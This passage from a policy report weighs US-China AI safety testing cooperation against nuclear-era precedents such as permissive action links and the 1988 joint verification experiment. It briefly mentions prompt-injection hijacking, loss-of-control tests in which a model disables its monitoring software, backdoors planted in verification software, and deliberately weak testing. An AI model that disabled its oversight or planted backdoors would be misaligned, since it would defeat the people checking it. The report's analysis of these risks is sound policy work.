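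An equal exchange of access would favor China. The United States would see many Chinese models only a few weeks before it could download them, while China would see American models that it might never otherwise get to examine. This is a good reason for Washington to refuse such an exchange, whatever it thinks of the Chinese institutes.

But the American advantage depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. The American and British institutes reported on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before its developer planned to release the weights. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. Alibaba already offers some models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies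 had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be allowed to download their models. If China stopped the downloads, the United States would gain much more from negotiated access.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what an outside evaluation can establish and how easily the result can be disputed. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked the setup by reproducing one of the company's published scores.

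CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance of success is *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ* converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI gave equal weight to the five fields and to the benchmarks within each field.

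| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

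DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the combined scale, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute the large difference to the first three benchmarks in the table. CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. PortBench is private to CAISI, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Under CAISI's weighting rule, these three of the nine benchmarks would carry half the total weight, because hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each.

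Brand and Lambert also think CAISI's test setups were too simple. CAISI gave the models a basic program for coding tasks, while developers train them to use more elaborate ones such as Claude Code. They add that Epoch's index has shown a gap of roughly three to seven months since early 2025. But Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

CAISI committed to the full set of tests before seeing the results, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it chose them to make DeepSeek look bad. A larger gap on private tests also fits the pattern in other data. But the exact figure of eight months is quite uncertain because of the weighting and the simple setups.

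The disagreement about the lag affects estimates of how much China would gain from joint testing. A six-week head start could close up to two-thirds of a two-month lag, but at most about a sixth of an eight-month lag. A short lag also means that Chinese developers have less left to learn from an American model.

### What the United States loses by excluding China

CAISI can measure what a Chinese model does, but it can't determine how the developer tested it or what the developer decided to leave out. Zhipu published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a model through instructions hidden in material it reads. Chinese testers working alongside Americans might reveal whether developers run such tests and how seriously they take them.

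Some former American officials make a similar case for talking to China at all. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who was senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going". She wanted to know about China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, including how to exploit them. This argument rests on American self-interest, so it can appeal to people who don't trust China, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send delegates who reveal very little.

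Past talks give reason to doubt how much Washington would learn. At the two governments' AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings, a US think tank, calls this a mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments still lack the administrative machinery to develop and carry out agreements on AI. Diplomats who have never tested a model cannot say much about how their country tests one. A joint test would bring together the people who do that work, but it would also give the Chinese side its best chance to learn from the Americans.

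Separate testing also makes results hard to compare. The two-month and eight-month estimates for V4 Pro came from different benchmarks. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Zhipu, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. If a similar difference affected a test of biological or hacking skills, the two governments could disagree about whether the same model was dangerous. Discussing test settings with a Chinese institute could settle some of these disputes without giving it access to an American model.

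The most direct harm from exclusion may come from weak safeguards on Chinese models that people outside China use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. Two major American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, had already integrated Zhipu's models, according to Just Security. American policy has done little to address the problem. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models did not cover open-source models.

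Joint testing could help Chinese developers find weaknesses in a model's safeguards before release, when they can still strengthen the safeguards or withhold the weights. After release, better refusals mainly stop casual misuse, because people who download the weights can remove them. However, a developer might ignore the testers' advice.

Some of these harms come less from China's exclusion than from American delays. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, according to the former State Department official, but the Commerce Department then held back the results for months. Washington could have warned users much sooner without any Chinese participation.

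## What nuclear safety cooperation between rivals shows

The United States has had to decide several times whether to share nuclear safety technology with a rival. An accident or unauthorised launch on the other side could have killed Americans, but helping to prevent one might have revealed how American weapons worked.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. The first PALs were little more than locks on the weapon's control and firing systems. Later ones encrypt settings that the warhead needs to fire, and some can permanently disable the weapon without a nuclear explosion if anyone tampers with it.

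In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy such locks for all nuclear weapons placed with NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about them. A speech could explain what the locks did and why the US government wanted them without revealing a circuit diagram or a code. Soviet engineers could then design locks for their own weapons.

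By contrast, the United States refused to help China with permissive action links (PALs). In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that the Chinese asked for help with PALs and that Agnew took the request to Washington. The Energy Department said that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

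The legal reason is weaker than it sounds. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but this doesn't cover China, which counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it exploded a nuclear weapon in 1964, before the 1967 cutoff. The treaty also forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, but a lock is not a weapon and does not give control over one.

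The treaty was a greater obstacle to helping Pakistan, which first tested a weapon in 1998. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million since the attacks of September 2001 helping Pakistan secure its arsenal. The administration paid for equipment and training but decided against sharing PALs, partly on legal grounds. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch.

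### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined why Washington shared some of this technology and withheld the rest. His *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) compares American decisions about the Soviet Union in the 1960s with later ones about Russia, China and Pakistan, drawing on archives and interviews. Washington had some interest in safer weapons in all four countries, so that interest alone can't explain the difference. Ding's explanation starts from the technology:

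1. Engineers can pass on a simple safety device by explaining the principle. The other side can work out the rest.
2. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Specialists from both sides have to work together to transfer it.
3. Such work is hard to confine to safety. Someone who explains how to build a modern lock into a warhead may have to discuss the warhead's firing system.
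4. Scientists who have already worked together can manage this risk better, because they know which subjects to avoid and have some reason to trust each other.

The PAL of 1962 was simple enough to describe in a speech. By the 1990s, American engineers had built the locks much more deeply into the warheads, so helping China would have meant sharing far more than McNaughton did. The Americans could give closer help to Russian scientists, with whom they had a working relationship by then.

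Ding's account fits the cases well, but there are only a few of them, and other explanations fit too. The United States was trying to keep a collapsing Russia from losing control of its weapons, and it faced no such emergency in China. The official reason for refusing China in the 1980s was legal. Fear of revealing secrets may have been behind it, but Hecker does not report that officials said so.

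### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it until 1990, largely because they disagreed about how to verify compliance. The United States doubted that distant instruments could measure Soviet tests precisely enough to reveal small violations. It wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, which requires an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the blast (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements like those used for earthquakes.

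The two governments settled the matter by trying out the methods together. Each country exploded a nuclear device at its own test site, and both measured it there, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that each explosion was to have a yield of 100 to 150 kilotons. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both teams brought their own equipment to both tests, according to the Center's *Lab-to-Lab*.

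CORRTEX measures how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. In hard rock, the distance the shock has travelled is roughly

*R* = 6.29 × *W*^0.175 × *t*^0.475

where *R* is in metres, *W* is the yield in kilotons and *t* is the time in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the shock from a 100-kiloton explosion has travelled about 14.1 metres and the shock from a 150-kiloton explosion about 15.1. A 1% error in the distance produces an error of about 6% in the yield, so the visitors had to know exactly where the cable lay.

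This measurement protected secrets because it revealed how much energy the device released and almost nothing about how the device worked. The visitors could stand beside the container that carried the device underground without seeing inside it. A cable so close to a bomb might also pick up electrical signals from it, and the verification rules that the two governments agreed in 1990 let the host take precautions against that. After the second test, the White House, which was promoting CORRTEX as its preferred method, said the experiments had demonstrated the method's "nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988).

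For the joint experiment, each government disclosed the yield of one explosion, a number it normally kept secret. When the United States set off two other devices in Nevada that summer, with Soviet scientists at the site, officials gave only an upper limit for their combined force and kept the size of each classified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*.

The experiment was also the first time that scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered these personal contacts a more important result than the measuring procedures. The task was so narrow that neither side had to trust the other very much, yet both date their laboratories' later cooperation from it, which supports Ding's point about working relationships.

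### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Chinese physicists first visited Los Alamos in 1978, and over the next decade the visitors included some of China's leading bomb designers. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the laboratory from 1986 to 1997, championed the exchanges, so his history is an insider's defence of them, though it also contains some good evidence against them.

Both countries used the visits to learn about each other's weapons programmes. Agnew brought rock samples home from Lop Nur to help Los Alamos learn how the ground there carried seismic waves, and so judge the size of Chinese tests from afar. In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites, and three of them had ties to American foreign intelligence analysis. The Chinese knew this and let them in. An advocate of exclusion could fairly argue that Chinese visitors to an American AI laboratory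 would also gather intelligence.

A formal exchange programme began in 1994. Hecker wanted it to include the safety of the weapons themselves, because he and his colleagues suspected that Chinese warheads lacked "one-point safety". A warhead is one-point safe if it will not produce a significant nuclear explosion when its conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. This depends on how the warhead is designed, so American scientists could hardly have helped China achieve it without discussing warhead design.

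The State Department restricted the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards on nuclear material, and officials from six agencies oversaw it. In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and track plutonium and uranium. A laboratory can learn these methods without revealing how it builds a bomb.

Despite friendly relations, the Chinese were not open about everything. While Hecker's delegation was visiting the main Chinese weapons laboratory in October 1994, the laboratory carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur, which Hecker did not know about at the time. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whose work Hecker cites, considers that test a substantial step towards missiles with several warheads.

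### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had given China missile technology. The committee later also investigated espionage at the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about the W88, a modern American submarine warhead. In 1999 the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use parts of it in its next missiles.

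Scholars at Stanford University replied that the report made alarming claims without enough evidence for readers to judge how much China had learned from spying and how much from open sources. They also wrote that "some important and relevant facts are wrong". But according to Hecker's summary, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, which had probably sped up parts of its programme. The panel thought China was more likely to have used the information in its own designs than to have copied American warheads, and it found no sign yet that the information had affected China's deployed missiles.

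The panel's findings support the committee's claim that a theft took place and the Stanford group's claim that its effects were exaggerated. They do not establish that the exchanges were to blame. The formal programme held its first workshops in 1996, a year after the informant came forward, so China cannot have learned about the W88 from them. It might have learned something from earlier visits, but according to Hecker nobody has proved the accusations of espionage at Los Alamos. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the scandal, pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with passing it to China.

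The satellite case supports the security objection better. Loral and Hughes were launching American civilian satellites on Chinese rockets, and investigators found that Loral's help had made the rockets significantly more reliable. A more reliable rocket can also carry a warhead more dependably, so this help, unlike a lock, improved what made the technology dangerous. Loral later paid a $14 million fine, and Hughes paid $32 million.

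The Jeremiah panel urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts before giving them up. But American agencies and members of Congress discouraged these contacts, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. When the Bush administration tried to revive the programme, a Chinese general demanded a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials were willing to call it legal but not beneficial, so the weapons laboratories never resumed it.

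Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes did recover, and Hecker credits it with large improvements in security. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes another programme, on nuclear terrorism and related risks, which Stanford ran from 2014 to 2020. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down, although experts from the two countries met unofficially near Beijing in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

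Ending the exchanges did not keep the Chinese weapons programme weak, and Washington lost one of its few views inside it. Hecker saw primitive facilities in 1994 and now judges China competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining warheads without test explosions. Russian weapons institutes had also worked with the Chinese since 1992, mostly on science relevant to weapons. Continued American cooperation might have made Chinese progress even faster, but nobody can measure that.

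Hecker also thinks China cared less about specific American secrets than about how American laboratories organised research, trained people and tied experiments to computer models. Information about a particular weapon goes out of date, he argues, while knowledge of how to run a good laboratory could last forever. He is replying to people who attribute China's success to theft, but his argument also suggests that a rival can gain a lot from visits in which nobody reveals a secret. The argument is weaker for AI, because Chinese developers already run laboratories that build models a few months behind the best American ones.

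### Which parts of AI testing resemble the lock

The closest thing in AI to a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, is protection against theft or unauthorised use of a model's weights. A developer might require two people to approve any copy of the weights and log each copy. American officials could recommend such rules to China without mentioning any American model. They would keep the layout of a real company's network secret, as they did the codes for their weapons. The rules would not protect open-weight models after release.

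Procedures for containing a model during a test are also separable. They cover how to keep an AI agent off the live internet, who can grant an exception, and who monitors the run and can stop it. The British institute's agents reached real targets online in July 2026, so each government has a direct interest in how well the other contains the models it tests. A Chinese developer would learn very little from a written procedure about how to build a stronger model.

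AI safeguards are only partly separable from the model itself. A filter that runs outside the model and blocks dangerous requests resembles an early permissive action link (PAL), a device that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, because a developer can explain the principle without describing the model. Refusals trained into the model are more like a modern PAL, because explaining how to make them robust means discussing training methods, some of which could also make the model more capable. A working method for getting past either kind of safeguard is closer to instructions for defeating a PAL.

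Sharing elicitation techniques can strengthen a rival's model, whereas McNaughton's speech about the lock on nuclear weapons could not have made a Soviet bomb more powerful. The answer key to a test on biological weapons also can't be shared without revealing the dangerous knowledge it contains.

A test score is more like the yield of an explosion. The 1988 experiment suggests that rivals can agree to reveal one number while hiding the device that produced it. But a cable in the rock measures whatever explodes, while a model's score also depends on the tester's skill and on whether the developer has supplied the version it intends to release. The two sides could also compare the yield with the treaty's limit of 150 kilotons. The United States and China have no agreed limit for a model's hacking score, so they would learn less from exchanging scores about whether either side should act.

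Ding's argument also implies that a subject can be safe to cover in a document but risky to work on in a shared laboratory. American testers could publish a rule on how many attempts to give a model at each task. But if they spent two weeks applying it beside Chinese colleagues, someone would soon ask why they had changed a prompt after the third failure, and an honest answer could reveal an elicitation technique. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the PAL case. It warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also advance its capabilities, and suggests that risk-management protocols or incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation. It also argues that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later, which would be harder if the two sides only exchanged documents.

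## Shared research and common testing protocols

Two rival governments can work together on AI safety without giving each other access to their models. They can support research that both sides will publish, or agree on how to run a test that each then runs at home. An Oxford-led study published by Bucknall and colleagues in April 2025 examines which kinds of shared work would help a rival.

### Four risks in four kinds of work

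Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which each party pursues a common aim on its own, from collaboration, in which the parties work together. Their example of collaboration is the joint testing by the American and British institutes. If the United States and China each applied the same protocol to their own models, that would be coordination.

Cooperation with a rival could go wrong in four ways, on their account:

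- It could make AI more capable everywhere. Some safety techniques also improve a model's performance, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- It could improve the rival's AI more than the leader's.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the defences of a country's computer networks.
- It could give a partner an opening for sabotage, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way around a system's protections) in software that both sides use.

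They then applied these risks to four kinds of technical work. The table condenses their reasoning.

| Work | More capable AI everywhere | Bigger gain for the rival | Other secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a model or data centre | unlikely, with some exceptions | avoidable if both sides already know the facts they are checking | possible, through details of chips and security systems | backdoors that let a cheat pass the check |
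| Protocols: writing down agreed procedures | very unlikely | minimal if both sides already have the knowledge | avoidable by leaving out national security topics | no direct opening, but states may bend standards to their advantage |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | possible, probably small | possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | depends on the system, unlikely for general testing software | misuse of computing power, backdoors |
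| Evaluations: methods for testing models | only indirectly | serious for elicitation techniques | serious for hacking, low for bias | low for shared question sets, higher for joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They added that governments need not rule out cooperation on the other two.

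These conclusions rest on argument and historical examples. The study did not measure how much any developer had gained from shared safety research, and it does not present its four risks as a complete list. It also deliberately did not examine the benefits of each kind of work. This omission matters, since the safest kinds may be safe partly because they teach nobody anything. A protocol that only records what both sides already know carries almost no risk of helping a rival, but its value has to come from both sides using it.

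American and Chinese researchers already do some of this work together. According to the study, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers, although Americans write most such papers without foreign co-authors. A government that wanted to rule out all shared safety research would have to end collaboration that has gone on for years, mostly in public.

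Shared infrastructure has become harder to justify since the study appeared. One of the study's suggestions was an international computing cluster for safety research, where researchers from several countries could work on very large models. Opening it to Chinese institutes would give them the kind of access to advanced chips that the Commerce Department restricted in November 2026, so the cluster would need strict limits on what they could run.

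### Research on checking claims

Verification researchers look for ways to confirm or refute a specific claim about an AI system. For example, a developer might claim that it did not train a model on a certain collection of documents about viruses. An evaluator might try to find out what the model was trained on, whereas a verifier would only have to establish whether the claim was true, and ideally would learn nothing else.

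Bucknall and colleagues consider the field suitable for rivals mainly because it is this narrow. They compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The two sides agree in advance on how much each can see. A method for proving how much computing power went into a training run could work similarly, since it would confirm the amount without revealing how to train a better model.

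The risks grow when researchers move from describing a method to installing equipment. Designing a monitoring device for AI chips requires knowing a lot about the chips, and inspectors who visit a data centre may learn about its physical and network security. The study suggests that devices that work independently of the chip's design could avoid part of this problem. The two governments could also develop the method in a purpose-built room with old chips, although the equipment would eventually have to work in a real data centre.

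Sabotage is a bigger worry here than leaks. A partner who planted a flaw in the software used to check compliance could later break an agreement and still pass the check. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the software in public and paying outsiders who find flaws in it. That would help, but under China's rule on reporting software flaws, a Chinese participant might have to tell the industry ministry about a flaw before anyone had fixed it. The two sides would have to settle this before relying on the software.

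Some branches of the field are a long way from practical use. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, has worked for some ordinary software for decades, but according to the study, existing methods are badly inadequate for language models and complex agents. Hardware checks on the use of computing power were also at an early stage when the study appeared. The lack of mature methods lowers the immediate benefit of cooperation, but it also means that neither side has much to give away.

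### Research on reliable tests

Much of the science of evaluation is ordinary statistics, which is hard to turn into an advantage over anyone. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the uncertainty in its score is roughly

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

at the usual 95% level. A model that solves half of 100 tasks therefore has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. With 1,000 tasks the margin falls to about 3 points. American and Chinese testers need to know this equally, and a joint paper on how many tasks a hacking test needs would not make any model better at hacking.

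Researchers could also share work on contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. Testers can check for it by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and seeing whether the model's score drops. Researchers could develop this method together on published mathematics questions and open-weight models, then apply it separately to their own secret tests.

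This research becomes sensitive when testers ask whether a low score is genuine, because the answer depends on elicitation. Testers can explain how they knew they had tried hard enough by giving a statistical rule, such as stopping when additional effort no longer raises the score. But answering the closely related question of what they tried could reveal an unpublished elicitation technique. A shared project could publish stopping rules and test them only with techniques that are already public.

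Tests for loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, may be easier to share than tests of weapons knowledge. The Center for American Progress (2026), a US think tank, argued before the September talks that the two governments needed a serious conversation about this risk. Testers could give a model a task in a simulated office and check whether the model disables the software that monitors it. Writing such a test requires no classified knowledge of biology. However, a developer could train a model to behave well on the published scenarios without making it safer elsewhere, so each side would also need private scenarios.

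### Common thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer or government is supposed to act, for example by strengthening safeguards or delaying a release. Developers in both countries already publish something similar. Bucknall and colleagues mention the safety commitments that companies made around the 2024 Seoul AI summit and a separate Chinese set from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Seventeen companies signed the Chinese commitments in the first round. Bucknall and colleagues see a role for governments in defining thresholds, deciding what should happen when a model crosses one, and checking whether companies keep their commitments.

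Defining a threshold by its outcome is much safer than defining it by the steps that lead to that outcome. A rival learns nothing about how to build a dangerous model from the threshold "the model can take over a defended company network without human help". A biological-danger threshold that listed the laboratory steps a model must be able to explain would be closer to a set of instructions.

Outcomes also need to be observable. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, treats that agreement as a warning for the AI talks, because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A threshold based on what a model did in a specified test would be easier to apply than one based on what it was designed to do, which would again require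 each government to trust the other's judgment of intent.

Official work on definitions has barely begun. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump said it was good to have safeguards, at least on a minimal basis. When a reporter asked what a minimal basis would mean, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

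Unofficial work has gone further. Brookings and a centre at Tsinghua University have brought experts together since 2019, and MacCarthy and Schonander write in Tech Policy Press that this dialogue contributed to a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, has proposed that the two governments go on to adopt common nonbinding guidelines for deploying frontier models, with guardrails against helping with cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

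Common thresholds would face political objections even if they revealed nothing. States and companies often try to shape international standards to suit themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give Chinese examples, though they regard China's misuse of standards bodies as the exception. The US government might also see a shared threshold as a first step toward shared regulation. According to VOA, Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A nonbinding definition that each government applies under its own laws would be more likely to survive that opposition.

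### Parallel testing

In parallel testing, the two governments would agree on a protocol, each test their own models with it, and exchange only the verdicts. Neither would query the other's models or read the transcripts. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a US think tank, has published a broader case for "AI safety in parallel", arguing for modest goals because the two countries will not move in lockstep.

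The scheme does well against the four risks. Sharing only verdicts would not make AI more capable anywhere, and a protocol built from published methods would give Chinese developers little they don't already have. Neither side would gain access to the other's systems, so there would be little opportunity for sabotage. Each side would mainly reveal whether a particular model had reached a certain level of danger.

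Choosing test questions is harder. If both governments use the same questions, they have to share them, and developers on both sides may train on them. If each government writes its own, neither has to share an answer key, but passing may not mean the same thing in both countries.

The American and Chinese governments could use open-weight models to compare their secret tests. Each could run its own test on the same five downloadable models, some American and some Chinese, and exchange the scores. If both tests ranked the models in roughly the same order and rated the same ones dangerous, the governments' verdicts on other models would be easier to compare. If the Chinese test cleared a model that the American test rated dangerous, the two sides would know they had a disagreement to resolve. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in a 1988 nuclear experiment, when they measured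 the same explosions with their own instruments, but here each team could work in its own country.

### Why believe the other side's verdict?

A government could mislead its partner by lying about the result, testing a weaker version of the model than the one it meant to release, or testing the right model without trying very hard. The last would be the hardest to detect, because the testers could follow every written rule and still get a low score by using a poor prompt.

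A government that wants its companies to release models quickly has a reason to report that those models are safe. A report that a model has crossed the threshold is usually more believable because it goes against that interest, although a government could also exaggerate a model's hacking skill to intimidate a rival.

The simplest check is to retest a model, which American testers can do once its Chinese developer publishes the weights. They can run the protocol themselves and compare the result with China's verdict. If China reports 20 verdicts in a year, two of them false, and the Americans retest five at random, they have about a 45% chance of including at least one false verdict. Choosing models that look suspicious would improve their chances, and the prospect of embarrassment might discourage some lies even if they tested only a few.

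A mismatch would not prove that anyone had cheated. If the threshold were 50 successes out of 100 tasks, a model that succeeds 55% of the time in the long run would still fall below it in about 13% of honest tests. The governments could reduce such disputes by running more tasks near the threshold or by reporting "too close to call" as a third verdict.

The tester could also prove which model it had tested. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file would produce a different string. If the tester sent its partner a hash of the model's weights along with the verdict, anyone could later check whether the published weights were the ones it had tested. The hash would not show how well the tester had done its work, or cover filters and other software outside the weights.

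Retesting favours the United States, which can download many Chinese models, while China could check a verdict on a closed American model only after its release and with its safeguards on. China would therefore have to trust more results it couldn't fully check, from a testing centre with close ties to American security agencies. Supporting reports from British testers would do little to reassure China, because Britain also has intelligence ties to the United States.

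Verification research might eventually narrow this gap. Bucknall and colleagues describe verifiable audits, whose reported results others can confirm. In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that a specific hidden model had produced a given score on a given test. Producing one takes many times more computing than the original calculation, which makes it impractical for a hacking test that uses 100 million tokens per attempt. A secure computing environment would need less computing, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. Neither method could show that the testers had chosen a good prompt, unless the protocol fixed the prompt in advance.

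Parallel testing can be worth doing even if each side doubts the other's results. A Chinese developer that tests a model properly before release may find and fix a weakness, whether or not American officials believe its report. The doubt is a problem only for decisions that depend on the results being true, such as an American promise to delay a model because China had reported delaying one. Such an agreement would need much better verification than currently exists.

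### What US export law permits

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations govern what Americans can send or show to foreigners. They generally do not apply to published information. They also do not cover the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. An American institute therefore does not need a licence to give a Chinese one a public test, a paper on sample sizes or free testing software.

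Unlike published material, unpublished know-how falls under the deemed export rule, even when an American explains it to a Chinese colleague in Washington. Whether the American needs a licence depends on the subject and the recipient. An American can share many general methods with an ordinary Chinese university without one. But the Commerce Department restricts some software for breaking into computers and is stricter about government users in China, so an unpublished hacking test could require a licence when an unpublished test for bias would not.

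The rules are stricter still for institutions on the Entity List, such as CnAISDA's member BAAI. Americans usually need a licence to give a listed institution anything that the regulations cover, including low-sensitivity technology that could otherwise go to China without one. The regulations do not cover published information, so an American can still send BAAI a public paper. A closed workshop would be riskier, because someone could reveal unpublished know-how when answering a question.

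Standards work has its own exception. In 2020 Commerce began to let Americans share some technology with Huawei, a blacklisted Chinese telecommunications company, when developing technical standards, and in 2022 it extended the exception to other listed organisations. The exception covers only less sensitive technology and software, and the standard must be intended for publication. A public testing protocol would fit these conditions much better than a secret agreement between two institutes.

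Other laws can apply even when export licences are not required. Americans may not knowingly assist Chinese military intelligence bodies, even if they hand over no controlled technology. Since 2011 Congress has repeatedly barred the White House science office from working bilaterally with China unless the office first certifies that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. Some of the testing centre's officials were due to move under that office's director, Michael Kratsios, which could affect what they may discuss.

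Partners also have to keep checking the list. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies on 23 November alone.

The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 made the limits harder to predict. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) describes a letter in which four House members asked Commerce what legal authority it had used, what technical evidence it had required and whether other models could face similar treatment. That summer, five Democratic senators complained of an "unpredictable approach" to overseeing frontier AI (Fortune, 2026). A lawyer advising a university on an exchange with China would now have to consider that Commerce might impose a new restriction without warning.

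Export law restricts companies and private researchers more than official exchanges, because the US government can usually authorise the transfer of a testing method it wants to share with China. The law therefore sets the default for unofficial contacts but does not determine whether the government should cooperate.

### The Liccardo-Kiley proposal

Two members of the House of Representatives from California have proposed changing some of these rules. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, said on 22 September 2026 that he and Kevin Kiley, an independent, would introduce a bill that day on AI safety coordination with China.

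According to the Indian news agency IANS, the bill would remove legal barriers that keep American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts. It would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate safeguards on model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reporting and verification of compliance. The negotiations would focus on loss of human control, models that do not follow their intended purposes, weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks. The bill would also establish a crisis hotline between the two governments.

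The proposal would authorise $100 million for CAISSI (still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the report), ten times its annual budget. The centre would use the money to bring together experts from companies, universities and civil society to develop common standards for testing and verification. The State and Commerce departments would have to brief Congress monthly on the negotiations.

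Participants would be forbidden to share:

- proprietary intellectual property;
- information that could support distillation;
- sensitive information about cybersecurity or national security.

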